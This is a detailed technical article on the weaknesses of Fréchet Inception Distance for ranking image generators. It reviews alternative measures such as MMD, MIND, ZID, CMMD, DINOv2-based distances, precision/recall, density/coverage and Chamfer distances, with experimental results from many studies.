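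With 2,048 features there are about 8.6 billion such products, so the researchers first replace the features with a smaller number of principal components. This loses some information. With 512 components, Inception-v3's accuracy on ImageNet validation images fell from 77.2% to 74.2%.

Comparing third moments as well still leaves the fourth and higher moments unchecked. Luzi and colleagues give an example in which two thirds of the values follow a normal distribution with variance ½ and one third follow a normal distribution with variance 2, both with mean 0. This mixture has the same first three moments as N(0, 1), so the Fréchet distance and KID between the two are both zero. But its fourth moment is 4.5 instead of 3, because extreme values are more common.

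### MMD with a Gaussian kernel

The Gaussian kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2h²), where the bandwidth h sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This kernel is characteristic, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In principle, it can therefore distinguish distributions that have the same mean and covariance, but this doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking of generators.

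In the four-point example with h = 2, the squared MMD is about 0.024 for model A and 0.0002 for model B, which correctly ranks B first. With h = 30, the values are about 0.000000009 and 0.000000024, so model A again has the lower value. When the bandwidth is much wider than the data, the kernel has nearly the same value for every pair of points and gives the third moment much less weight than the second. Evaluators often set h to the median distance between images, which avoids this extreme.

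MMD can also miss a difference in spread when the data have many dimensions. If a generator's images vary too little, they will be more similar to one another than two images chosen at random from the real and generated images combined, while the real images will be less similar. MMD adds these two deviations, so they can largely cancel. Chen's *Cursive* (2026) shows this with samples of 100 from distributions that differ only in spread. As the number of dimensions grew to 30,000, MMD detected the difference much less often, while a test that kept the two deviations separate still detected it almost every time.

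The Gaussian kernel did little better than FID in the experiment with 4,096 copies of one picture. Its MMD fell to 12.2% of the starting value, compared with 11.2% for FID.

### Sorting projections

Berthet and colleagues propose MIND, the Monge Inception Distance, which compares whole distributions along one direction at a time:

1. Pick a random direction in the feature space and project every image's features onto it, which gives one number per image.
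2. Sort the numbers for the real images and for the generated ones.
3. Pair the two lists in order and average the squared differences.
4. Repeat for up to 1,000 directions, average the results and multiply by three times the number of features, which puts the score on roughly the same scale as FID.

The third step gives the exact squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of numbers, with no Gaussian assumption. In the four-point example, this distance is 1.33 for model A and 0.08 for model B. Its average over all directions is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

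MIND also needs fewer images than FID. Berthet and colleagues recommend 5,000 instead of FID's usual 50,000, and at those sizes MIND took less than a hundredth of the time to calculate. With 5,000 images, MIND reliably separated real ImageNet photographs from images generated by a diffusion model, while FID needed more than 10,000.

MIND's weakness is that a difference in the full feature space may be small along most directions. A random projection mixes all 2,048 features, and such mixtures tend to look more Gaussian than the features themselves, which can hide differences in higher moments. This may be why the altered copies of one picture still lowered MIND to 31.1% of its starting value with no visible improvement in the images. MIND was nevertheless more robust than the other measures.

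### A test built from six comparisons

Chen proposes ZID, which avoids the cancellation in MMD. It calculates the total similarity within the real sample and within the generated sample. One component is large when both totals are unusually high or low, and another is large when they move in opposite directions. ZID calculates both components for each of three measures of similarity, one based on the ranking of nearest neighbours and two using Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths. It then combines the six components so that one large value is enough for a high score.

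To judge significance, the evaluator shuffles the labels "real" and "generated" many times and recalculates the score. ZID can also indicate whether a generator's images vary too much or too little, which FID can't do.

Chen made mild and severe alterations to real CIFAR-10 features and checked how often each measure gave the severe alteration the worse score. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Each sample had 200 images and 128 components.

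| Alteration | FID | KID | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 98% | 100% | 99% |
| Reduced variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |
| Skewness, moments matched | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Heavier or lighter tails, moments matched | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Nonlinear dependence, moments matched | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Extra clusters, moments matched | 55% | 59% | 83% |

For the last four alterations, Chen restored the original mean and covariance, and FID did no better than guessing. KID did little better on skewness, even though it uses third moments. The 27% for reduced variety has a different cause. Reducing variety changes the covariance matrix, so population FID would detect it. But it also lowers FID's bias, which is large with only 200 images, so the worse sample often gets the lower score.

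A ZID score measures the strength of the evidence for a difference, which depends on the sample size as well as on the difference itself. Scores are therefore comparable only when they use the same number of images, the same features and the same reference set. ZID was also weaker than FID at detecting missing classes. When Chen removed two of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, a test based on FID detected the change in 93% of trials and ZID in 85%. With half of the 200 classes missing from a smaller version of ImageNet, the rates were 94% and 80%.

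Density-based measures also avoid the Gaussian assumption. In *FLD+*, Jeevan, Nixon and Sethi (2024) train a normalizing flow, a network that can calculate probability densities, on the features of real images. They compare the average log-likelihoods of generated and real images. This could reveal images that are unlikely to be real, but it can miss a model that generates realistic images in the wrong proportions. In the four-point example, all four points are equally likely under the data, so models A and B would both get the same score as the data.

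### Whether ordinary GANs match the moments by accident

Defenders of FID can point out that all these counterexamples were constructed deliberately. There is no reason to expect an ordinary GAN to get about two million means, variances and covariances right while getting the rest of the distribution badly wrong. Even with one feature, a small change can break the match. If 2% of model A's images moved from −1 to 1, its mean would shift by 0.04 and its FID would rise to 0.0016, enough to put model B first.

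Measures that use more than two moments tend to agree with FID on real generators. Berthet and colleagues found that MIND with 5,000 images correlated closely with FID at 50,000 during the training of a diffusion model, particularly in the later stages. Chen tested a version of StyleGAN with increasing truncation, which restricts the noise inputs to more typical values and so reduces the variety of the faces. FID, KID, Gaussian-kernel MMD and ZID all ranked the settings in the same order. For a diffusion model with four strengths of guidance, the same setting was closest to the data by FID, KID and ZID.

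This evidence covers settings that differ in fairly obvious ways. It is less informative about late snapshots with almost equal FIDs, where a small difference in higher moments could matter more than the difference in FID. Still, it is good reason to think that matched moments rarely cause large mistakes among ordinary GANs.

The defence weakens as developers push harder to lower FID. Picking the snapshot with the lowest FID from a few hundred favours models that happen to match the two moments, but it can only choose among models that training has already produced. FD-loss trains the generator to match those moments, so a low FID is then poor evidence of good images, as the stress test showed.

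Calculating MIND or a Gaussian-kernel MMD on the Inception features of those damaged images would help to find the cause. If either measure scored them much worse than the original generator's images, the features contained evidence of the damage and FID discarded it. If both measures also improved, the problem would more likely be Inception-v3.

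## The view that Inception features look at the wrong things

Inception-v3 learned its features by classifying photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, so the features may contain little information about details that don't help with that task. If they change a lot when a bow tie appears but hardly at all when a face is distorted, FID can rank generators wrongly, and neither using more images nor replacing the Fréchet formula with another distance on the same features would fix that.

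### What changes FID in a portrait

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, point out that the pool features are only one step from the class labels. Inception-v3 computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the 2,048 features, then converts the scores into probabilities. For training snapshots of StyleGAN2, the Fréchet distance between class scores correlated almost perfectly with ordinary FID.

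They made heatmaps to find out which parts of a generated portrait affect FID:

1. Compute the feature means and covariances of 50,000 real portraits and 49,999 generated ones.
2. Add one more generated portrait and recalculate FID.
3. Take the 2,048 maps that Inception-v3 produces just before its last pooling layer. Each map is an 8 × 8 grid laid over the image, and its average is one pool feature. Weight each map by how strongly a small change in it would alter FID.
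4. Add up the weighted maps and enlarge the result to the size of the portrait.

The heatmap is brightest where the most influential features are active. In portraits based on FFHQ, these areas were usually outside the face. They matched the object to which Inception-v3 gave the highest probability, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard, because ImageNet has no class for people or faces. It has several classes for cats, and heatmaps of generated cats were much better centred on the animal.

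As a check, the researchers added noise to half the pixels in each portrait. FID rose more when they chose the half that the heatmap marked as important.

### A lower FID from the same generator

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues then tried to lower StyleGAN2's FID without improving its images. They counted how often each ImageNet class was the top prediction for 50,000 real portraits, and selected generated portraits to match those counts. This alone reduced FID from 5.30 to 4.70.

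A more general method matched all the features at once:

1. Generate 250,000 candidate images.
2. Give each candidate a weight, and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise the FID between the weighted candidates and the real images.
3. Draw 50,000 images from the candidates, using the weights as probabilities. The same image can appear more than once.

For portraits, FID fell to 1.78. The images with the largest and smallest weights looked much alike, and both groups contained realistic faces and obvious failures in roughly equal proportions. The table shows how much the Fréchet distance fell with features from Inception-v3 and three other networks. ResNet-50 is another ImageNet classifier, SwAV learned from images without class labels, and CLIP learned to match images with captions.

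| Dataset | FID before | FID after | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ portraits | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% |
| LSUN cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% |
| LSUN cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% |
| LSUN places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −38% | −17% | −11% |
| AFHQ dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% |

Resampling changes the mix of images, so a defender of FID could argue that the mix really improved. Most likely it improved slightly and FID greatly exaggerated the gain. A substantially better mix of faces should also have lowered the distance on CLIP features by more than 4%. That distance can fall much further when images improve, as in another of the paper's comparisons, where it fell by about 40% and the images looked better.

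Finite-sample bias can't explain much of the fall in FID. The paper's scores for the same portrait generator at smaller sample sizes imply a bias of about 0.7 at 50,000 images, but FID fell by 3.5. Population FID must therefore have fallen too.

Comparing only the mean and covariance isn't the main cause either. KID and MMD with a Gaussian kernel also respond to higher moments, yet both fell by 88% on the portraits. Both used Inception features, so changing the distance while keeping the network would not have exposed the problem.

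### GANs that train with ImageNet classifiers

A GAN can get the same advantage without any resampling. The discriminator of Projected FastGAN uses features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, so the generator is trained against a network that already responds to ImageNet classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that the generator therefore learns to reproduce the class-related details of the training images, which lowers FID even if the faces are no better.

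In a comparison on FFHQ at similar FIDs and similar variety, Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces than StyleGAN2 and had a much higher Fréchet distance on CLIP features. In an earlier study by the developers of Projected GAN, people had also preferred StyleGAN2's portraits. *BRICS* (2023) reports that Projected GAN had the lowest FID of the methods compared but the highest distance on CLIP features.

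The two GANs differ in more than their discriminators, so these comparisons don't prove that ImageNet training caused the low FID. A better test would be to train the same GAN with and without an ImageNet classifier and compare the images at equal FID.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID highly dependable for following a training run. They also consider it generally reliable for choosing hyperparameters, based on conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generators. They warn about using it to compare different architectures or training methods, because one of them may be better at reproducing irrelevant ImageNet details. FID is therefore safer for choosing between snapshots of one GAN than between GANs from different papers.

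### Which images people mistake for photographs

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of FID against human judgement. It covered 41 generators, including GANs and diffusion models, with 13 trained on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet, nine on FFHQ and eight on LSUN-Bedroom. The 1,036 paid participants gave more than 207,000 answers.

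At least 25 people judged each model. After 40 practice images, each person saw 100 real and 100 generated images in random order and decided whether each was real. The participants knew that half were real and learned the correct answer after every choice. A model's human error rate is the share of images people misjudged, so 50% would mean they did no better than guessing.

The rank correlations below come from the published figures. A value of 1 means the metric ranked the models exactly as people did, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated. The last column uses the Fréchet formula with features from DINOv2, a network trained on 142 million images without class labels.

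| Dataset | Models | FID | Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | 11 | −0.15 | 0.84 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | −0.17 | 0.98 |
| FFHQ | 9 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

FID did well on CIFAR-10, where the models ranged from very poor to excellent, but its rankings on ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom were almost unrelated to realism. The lowest FID for bedrooms was 1.79, from a version of Projected GAN, but people trying to tell its images from real ones were wrong only 14.8% of the time. They were wrong 38.7% of the time with ADM, a diffusion model with a higher FID of 2.20.

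Stein and colleagues conclude that FID is unfair to diffusion models and that DINOv2 largely solves the problem. Their results on ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom strongly support this, but their results on FFHQ, a dataset of portraits, don't. On FFHQ, DINOv2 gave StyleGAN-XL a much better score than InsGen, another GAN, although people misjudged 16.0% of images in the StyleGAN-XL test and 25.5% in the InsGen test. Both correlations for FFHQ are imprecise because they are based on only nine models.

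DINOv2's advantage is also smaller if we compare only GANs. On CIFAR-10 and FFHQ, both metrics pick the GAN with the highest human error rate. On LSUN-Bedroom, DINOv2 correctly picks StyleGAN, while FID picks a version of Projected GAN. On ImageNet, both pick StyleGAN-XL (15.3% error rate) over GigaGAN (21.2%). A developer who switched to DINOv2 would have chosen a more realistic GAN on one of the four datasets.

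Human error rate measures realism, not coverage, so a model with more varied images could deserve a better rank than people give it. Stein and colleagues measured the variety within each ImageNet class and found that differences in variety didn't explain why FID disagreed with the raters. GigaGAN, for example, captured less of the real data's variety than most of the diffusion models but had a lower FID.

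For each feature network, the Fréchet distance, its extrapolation to infinitely many images and the kernel distance used in KID ranked the generators in nearly the same order. The choice of network affected the rankings much more. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a version of ImageNet with more images and classes, still produced heatmaps with the same narrow focus as Inception-v3, while DINOv2's heatmaps usually covered the main objects and the overall structure of the image.

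SwAV and a small version of CLIP both matched human judgments relatively poorly. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used that size of CLIP to check their resampled images, so their check would be more convincing with a larger version.

### Distortions that lower FID

Heusel and colleagues had shown that FID rises when images become noisy or blurred. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) found a kind of damage that lowers it. They converted generated images into tokens using VQGAN, a network that represents an image as a set of tokens from a fixed list of visual patterns. They then replaced each token with a random one with a probability of 20% and converted the tokens back into images. The images were visibly worse, but their FID fell from 21.40 to 18.02.

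The images came from Muse, a text-to-image generator. When the researchers distorted photographs from COCO, a set of captioned everyday scenes, and compared them with the originals, FID also fell over the first few levels of distortion. Muse isn't a GAN, but FID depends only on the images, so a GAN whose images had the same faults would get the same score.

Jayasumana and colleagues also compared the full version of Muse with one that stopped refining its images early. For each of 1,633 prompts, three people compared an image from each version. The metrics used COCO photographs as the reference set.

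| | Full version | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by raters | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| FID extrapolated to infinitely many images | 20.16 | 17.19 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The early version had better FID and KID scores, although people clearly disliked it. Bias is an unlikely cause, because extrapolation left the gap in FID almost unchanged. However, the raters judged images for different prompts from those used for FID and compared only the quality of individual images, so the early version could in principle have covered the variety of COCO better.

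CMMD, the metric that Jayasumana and colleagues propose, agreed with the raters. It is the squared MMD between CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel, multiplied by 1,000 to make the numbers easier to read. It also rose steadily as they replaced more tokens. CMMD differs from FID in both its features and its distance, so this experiment can't show which change helped. The resampling experiment suggests that the features mattered more, because a Gaussian kernel on Inception features was no harder to game than FID.

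### Whether a new network brings new biases

Jung and Keuper (2021), in *Internalized Biases in Fréchet Inception Distance*, agree that FID doesn't match human perception but doubt that replacing Inception-v3 would solve the problem. They found that other image classifiers also bias the ranking of GANs, but in different ways.

This is strong evidence against replacing one classifier with another. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude from their tests with CLIP that the agreement Lucic and colleagues found between Inception-v3 and VGG is probably limited to ImageNet classifiers. Jung and Keuper's result is less informative about DINOv2 and CLIP, which were trained differently.

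Later work shows that the choice of replacement network matters. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) tested many networks in a version of the Fréchet distance that also accounts for the text prompt. Networks trained on more images tended to agree better with human preferences. The correlation was highest for networks with an intermediate number of features, and lower at the extremes of 256 features (0.67) and 1,536 features (0.75).

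Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, argue that CLIP and DINOv2 share some of Inception-v3's weaknesses. A network that learns to recognise a dog in any photograph comes to ignore differences in sharpness and texture that people notice in generated images. Most networks also reduce each image to one list of features, which can hide a small local fault such as a malformed hand.

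Jia and colleagues' alternative converts each image into 128 tokens from a list of 4,096. It compares how often each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the real and generated images. The tokens come from a network that learned to reconstruct images, so they should preserve more of an image's appearance than Inception features do. Jia and colleagues report that their method agrees with human judgements better than existing metrics do on several benchmarks, including one with 62 kinds of image, from photographs to scientific diagrams.

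The theoretical argument for using tokens instead of Inception features is weaker. By a standard result in information theory, features can't contain more information about an image's quality than the image itself. This is equally true of tokens, so the result gives no reason to prefer them, and the case for them depends on the experiments.

Another risk is that developers will build generators on the same networks that evaluators use, as already happened with ImageNet classifiers. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) evaluates one generator that works in a space built on DINOv2 features. It therefore treats CMMD as more independent than a DINOv2-based measure for that generator, and reports both. Using two unrelated networks is sensible because a generator is less likely to gain an accidental advantage on both.

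### How the reference set changes what FID rewards

The same improvement can also affect FID differently depending on which real images serve as the reference set. Lee and Pak (2026) tested this in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* using Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model that refines an image in steps. They used six reference sets and eight step counts from 15 to 50, and generated one image for each reference image. More steps generally produced better images according to ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences.

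They described each reference set by its density and effective rank. Density is the average of −log(distance), where the distance runs from an image's features to those of its 80th nearest neighbour, so it is higher when the images are more alike. Effective rank measures how many directions the features spread over.

Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. The last two columns of the table show how much of the variation in FID across the eight settings each could account for, on a scale from 0 to 1.

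| Reference set | Density | Effective rank | FID with more steps | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ (portraits) | −2.36 | 1,220 | Falls | 0.951 | 0.001 |
| FFHQ (portraits) | −2.48 | 1,243 | Falls | 0.989 | 0.672 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | −2.67 | 1,337 | Rises | 0.676 | 0.833 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | −2.68 | 1,431 | Rises | 0.690 | 0.949 |
| MJHQ-30K (Midjourney images) | −2.74 | 1,341 | In between | 0.734 | 0.025 |
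| Flickr30K (captioned photographs) | −2.80 | 1,341 | Rises | 0.314 | 0.850 |

FID improved along with the images when the reference set was portraits, but got worse when it was COCO, ImageNet or Flickr30K. On those three sets FID followed recall more closely than precision, so a loss of variety could outweigh the gain in quality. This may partly explain why the early version of Muse got a better FID than the later one when Jayasumana and colleagues scored them against COCO.

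How FID changed with the number of steps differed between reference sets, and density accounted for 71% of those differences. The figure was 76% for KID and 83% for the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features, so changing the distance or the feature network did not remove the effect.

Six reference sets are too few to establish that density is the cause. The two portrait sets differ from the other four in many ways. MJHQ-30K also doesn't fit the pattern well, because its density is lower than COCO's but FID did not clearly rise. The study used only one generator, which was not trained specifically on any of the reference sets, whereas a GAN normally is trained on the set it is compared with.

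Lee and Pak recommend using FID with concentrated reference sets such as FFHQ. That may be good advice for tuning one generator, but FFHQ is also where Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found the strongest response outside the face. Stein and colleagues found two GANs that both had an FID of 3.46 on FFHQ but had human error rates of 25.5% and 12.0%.

### Resizing, compression and software

Some differences in FID come from how evaluators prepare the images and which version of Inception-v3 they use. Stein and colleagues found that the FID of one StyleGAN2 model on FFHQ was 4.30 or 5.30 depending on which of two standard methods they used to shrink the real photographs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues got 5.30 for their own StyleGAN2 model with the original version of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the PyTorch version.

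Such differences can easily change a ranking that combines scores from different papers. They matter less if a developer evaluates every candidate in the same way. That includes using the same file format for all the images, because Parmar and colleagues found that compression can change FID considerably.

Careful resizing doesn't solve the problem of irrelevant features. Jayasumana and colleagues resized images the way Parmar and colleagues recommend, and FID still gave the worse version of Muse the better score.

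### What a new feature network would cure

If FID used features from a network that didn't learn from ImageNet classes, a GAN should no longer get a better score for matching the number of seat belts in the real portraits. GANs that train with ImageNet classifiers should also lose some of their advantage. The results on ImageNet and LSUN-Bedroom suggest that replacing Inception with DINOv2 would correct many of the wrong rankings between GANs and diffusion models.

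Switching to DINOv2 wouldn't remove bias, which affects any estimated Fréchet distance, but it does reduce the number of images needed. Stein and colleagues found that DINOv2's relative error with 20,000 images was about the same as Inception-v3's with 50,000. When they extrapolated the DINOv2 distances of the 11 ImageNet models to infinitely many images, the scores fell by 7.8 to 9.3 points. The order stayed the same, so bias probably did little harm in that comparison, but it could still reverse the order of two models with closer scores.

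Replacing the Inception network also wouldn't let FID distinguish between distributions with the same mean and covariance. Chen's proof that different distributions can share both applies to any set of features. CMMD addresses this problem and the problem with Inception's features, at least in principle, by using MMD with a Gaussian kernel on features from a different network.

In the experiment with smiling and non-smiling faces, MMD made far fewer clear errors than FID with the same Inception features and images, so the features weren't the main problem there either.

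## The view that no single score can rank generators

A generator can fail by making unrealistic images or by missing some of the variety in the real data, and FID combines both faults in one number. Suppose a feature of the real images follows N(0, 1). A generator whose values follow N(0, 0.5²) makes images that are too alike, while one with N(0, 1.5²) makes too many extreme images. Both have a population FID of 0.25, so a developer couldn't tell them apart by FID even with more images. Supporters of this view therefore want at least two scores, one for fidelity and one for coverage.

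Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, found the same problem in trained GANs. Two GANs trained on MNIST had an FID of 49, but one made clean images of only some of the digits, while the other made poor images of all ten. A digit classifier's average confidence was 96.7% on the clean images and 88.6% on the poor ones. On CelebA, a GAN with an FID of 65 made reasonable faces but too many dark pictures, while another with an FID of 62 made more varied faces with more artefacts.

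Real photographs can produce the same effect. Sajjadi and colleagues used five classes of CIFAR-10 as the reference set. A set missing one of those classes had about the same FID as a set containing all five plus a sixth.

Which MNIST GAN is better depends on whether the developer needs clean digits or all ten of them, so none of this shows that FID picks the wrong model. The objection is that FID doesn't reveal this trade-off.

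### Precision and recall

Sajjadi and colleagues borrowed the terms precision and recall from the evaluation of classifiers. Precision is the share of the generator's images that could have come from the real data, and recall is the share of the real data that the generator could have produced.

These definitions are clear when a mode is completely missing, but not when a generator makes every mode in the wrong proportions. An excess of smiling faces could count as a loss of precision, and the resulting shortage of other faces as a loss of recall. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore calculate a curve of possible answers. If P(i) and Q(i) are the shares of real and generated images in group i, each positive number λ gives one point on the curve:

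precision = Σ min(λP(i), Q(i))

recall = Σ min(P(i), Q(i)/λ)

A very large λ gives the highest precision, which equals the share of generated images that fall in groups containing any real images, and a very small λ gives the highest recall. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal one minus the total variation distance.

The curve shows the failure of model A from the earlier four-point example, which has an FID of 0 but never produces one of four equally common modes. Its highest precision is 1, but its highest recall is only 0.75. At λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.67.

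Sajjadi and colleagues form the groups by sorting the pool features of all the images into 20 clusters. The precision-recall curves of the two MNIST GANs with an FID of 49 cross at a recall of about 0.6. The GAN with the clean digits has higher precision than the other below that recall and lower precision above it.

Practitioners have preferred single values of precision and recall to the whole curve, as *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) notes. The best-known version comes from *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*:

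1. Take 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and compute their features with the VGG-16 classifier.
2. Draw a ball around each real image in the feature space, just large enough to reach its third-nearest neighbour among the other real images. Together, the balls approximate the region that real images occupy.
3. Precision is the share of generated images that lie inside at least one of these balls.
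4. Draw balls around the generated images in the same way. Recall is the share of real images that lie inside at least one of them.

The number of neighbours, k, is a compromise because a larger k makes the balls bigger and raises both scores, while a smaller k leaves gaps between the balls.

### GANs with similar FIDs and different faults

The researchers tested their measure on sets of StyleGAN portraits that differed in training time and variety. Two sets had almost the same FID. One contained good portraits with somewhat reduced variety. The other was more varied, but nearly all its portraits were poor, and its precision was much lower. It is hard to think of a use for which the low-quality set would be better. A third set clearly had the best FID, even though some of its faces were distorted.

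FID can also hide a lack of variety. BigGAN's images of lemons and broccoli had good FIDs but very low recall. According to the researchers, real photographs of these classes vary little, so the Fréchet distance stays small even if a generator misses much of the variation.

In comparisons of different versions of StyleGAN, FID tended to favour high recall over high precision. For example, removing a layer designed to increase variety raised precision and lowered recall, and FID got worse. The one exception was randomly shifting the images shown to the discriminator, which also raised precision and lowered recall but slightly improved FID.

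### Trading variety for quality

A developer can make this trade after training by truncating the generator's input. StyleGAN first converts its random noise into an intermediate vector w. The usual form of truncation moves w towards the average vector, a:

truncated w = a + ψ(w − a)

Setting ψ to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 generates every image from the same average vector. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* reports that, in tests on StyleGAN portraits, lowering ψ raised precision and reduced recall, which reached zero at ψ = 0.

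Researchers often report the FID of an untruncated generator but illustrate their papers with truncated images, which have less variety and often a worse FID. This suggests that FID doesn't reflect what they want from individual pictures. But the practice also partly supports choosing by FID. It makes some sense to favour recall when choosing the model, because truncation can improve the quality of a varied generator's images but can't add variety that the generator never learned.

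Truncation also revealed a weakness in precision and recall. Replacing a random subset of the input vectors with the average vector filled the set with near-copies of one good face. Precision rose, and recall increased slightly instead of falling. The method did much worse on FID because FID depends on how often each kind of image appears.

### Density and coverage

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, found more problems with the nearest-neighbour version. When they compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, precision was 0.68 and recall 0.67, although both should have been close to 1. In another test, they gradually moved generated samples from nine of ten modes into the tenth. Recall didn't reflect the loss of variety until about 90% of the samples were in one mode.

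Unusual images inflate recall because their neighbours are far away, which makes their balls very large. Naeem and colleagues set aside roughly the most unusual tenth of StyleGAN's images, many of them distorted. Adding these images back raised recall by more than 11% on CelebA and 15% on bedrooms.

Their alternatives, density and coverage, use only the balls around real images:

- Density counts how many real balls contain each generated image, averages the counts and divides by k.
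- Coverage is the share of real balls that contain at least one generated image.

If the two distributions are identical, density averages exactly 1, and coverage averages about 1 − 1/2ᵏ for large samples of equal size, which is 0.97 for the recommended k of 5. Coverage fell steadily in the test with ten modes, and adding the unusual StyleGAN images raised it by less than 2%.

### Two pentagons

Vashist and colleagues built a small example in which none of these measures works properly. The real data are the five corners of a regular pentagon, each 1 unit from the centre. The generated data are the centre and the corners of a second pentagon, about 12% larger and rotated so that its corners point between those of the first.

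With k = 1, each real ball has a radius of about 1.18. All five balls contain the centre, and each corner of the larger pentagon lies inside two of them, so precision and coverage are both 1. The generated ball around the centre has a radius of about 1.12 and contains every real point, so recall is also 1. The Fréchet distance is 0 because the sample means and covariances match.

Density is 15/6 = 2.5. Density averages 1 when the two distributions are identical, so a careful evaluator could take 2.5 as a warning, though Vashist and colleagues treat it as better than perfect.

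Eleven points can't show how often such failures occur in practice. Vashist and colleagues also damaged 5,000 photographs by adding noise to a compressed version of each. Precision and recall on DINOv2 features stayed at 1.00 even when the damage was visible. But this test was particularly hard for the ball-based measures, because the reference set contained the undamaged original of every picture.

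### Fourteen basic checks

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of fidelity and coverage measures on simple artificial data. Fourteen of its checks tested whether a score responds sensibly to a known difference between two distributions. Precision and density each passed eight, while recall and coverage passed only five. In the most successful pair, a probabilistic version of precision and recall, the precision measure passed nine and the recall measure passed seven.

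All 12 measures failed to detect a large difference in one dimension when many other dimensions were identical. They also gave the wrong values for two hypercubes that share a fifth of their volume. In 64 dimensions, cubes with sides of length 1 overlap this much if one is shifted by only 0.025 along each dimension. The total shift is about 0.2, while two random points in the same cube are typically more than 3 apart, so the shift has little effect on measures based on distances between points.

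Räisä and colleagues conclude that all current measures of fidelity and diversity are flawed, and that none can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms. Their results are less of a problem for a developer who only wants to rank candidates. Many of the failures in their wider set of checks occurred because scores didn't get close enough to 0 or 1, which needn't change the ranking. They also accept that an imperfect measure can be useful. They didn't run the same checks on FID, so their results don't show that it would do better overall.

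Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) responded with two new measures in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. Their version of coverage counts the generated images in the ball around each real image, up to a maximum of k, instead of recording only whether there is at least one. They then calibrate the result so that a score of 0.8 means the same coverage as a set with 80% good images and 20% bad ones.

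*CADMA* (2026) pairs each generated image with at most one nearby real image, so a few generated images can't cover many real ones. One test moved samples from six modes into a seventh, which should have lowered coverage gradually from 1 to 1/7. Across this and three similar tests, the average error was about 0.21 for both recall and the original coverage measure, 0.035 for the version by Salvy and colleagues, and 0.027 for the new measure. The new measure's developers chose the tests, but the results suggest that better counting can fix some of the faults in earlier measures.

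### Chamfer distance

Vashist and colleagues abandon the balls and measure distances directly. Their two scores adapt the Chamfer distance, which computer vision researchers use to compare sets of points:

- Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated image to the nearest real one.
- Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real image to the nearest generated one.

Lower is better for both distances. The scores for the two pentagons are about 0.72 and 0.66, so they show a difference, but two random samples from the same distribution would also score above 0. Only a generator that reproduced all the real images would score 0 on both, so these distances can't expose a model that has memorised its training data.

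Vashist and colleagues applied the scores to recent ImageNet generators, using 100,000 images from each. The table shows three of the possible pairs. Every column except FID uses DINOv2 features, and the Chamfer distances are multiplied by 100.

| Model | FID | Fréchet distance on DINOv2 | Precision | Recall | Chamfer-Fidelity | Chamfer-Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting-L | 1.24 | 213.14 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 68.96 | 57.05 |
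| iMF-XL/2 | 1.48 | 138.65 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 61.67 | 54.47 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 2.09 | 318.00 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 76.17 | 62.56 |
| DiT-XL/2, 250 steps | 1.92 | 108.55 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 58.00 | 53.91 |
| iMF-M/2 | 2.09 | 207.64 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 65.84 | 56.65 |
| IMM, 4 steps | 2.19 | 163.24 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 67.01 | 55.63 |

Drifting-L and iMF-XL/2 both generate an image in a single step. Drifting-L has the lower FID but is worse on every other measure. StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, has nearly the same FID as the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 but is much worse on both Chamfer distances.

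These two pairs are weak evidence against using a single score. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features is also a single score, and it ranks the models in each pair the same way as both Chamfer distances, so the problem is more likely to be Inception-v3.

The full results support the same conclusion. They cover 32 generators, some of them the same model at different settings, which makes 496 pairs. In 461 of these, one generator is better on both Chamfer distances. FID gives the worse generator the better score in 117 of the 461, while the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features does so in only 19.

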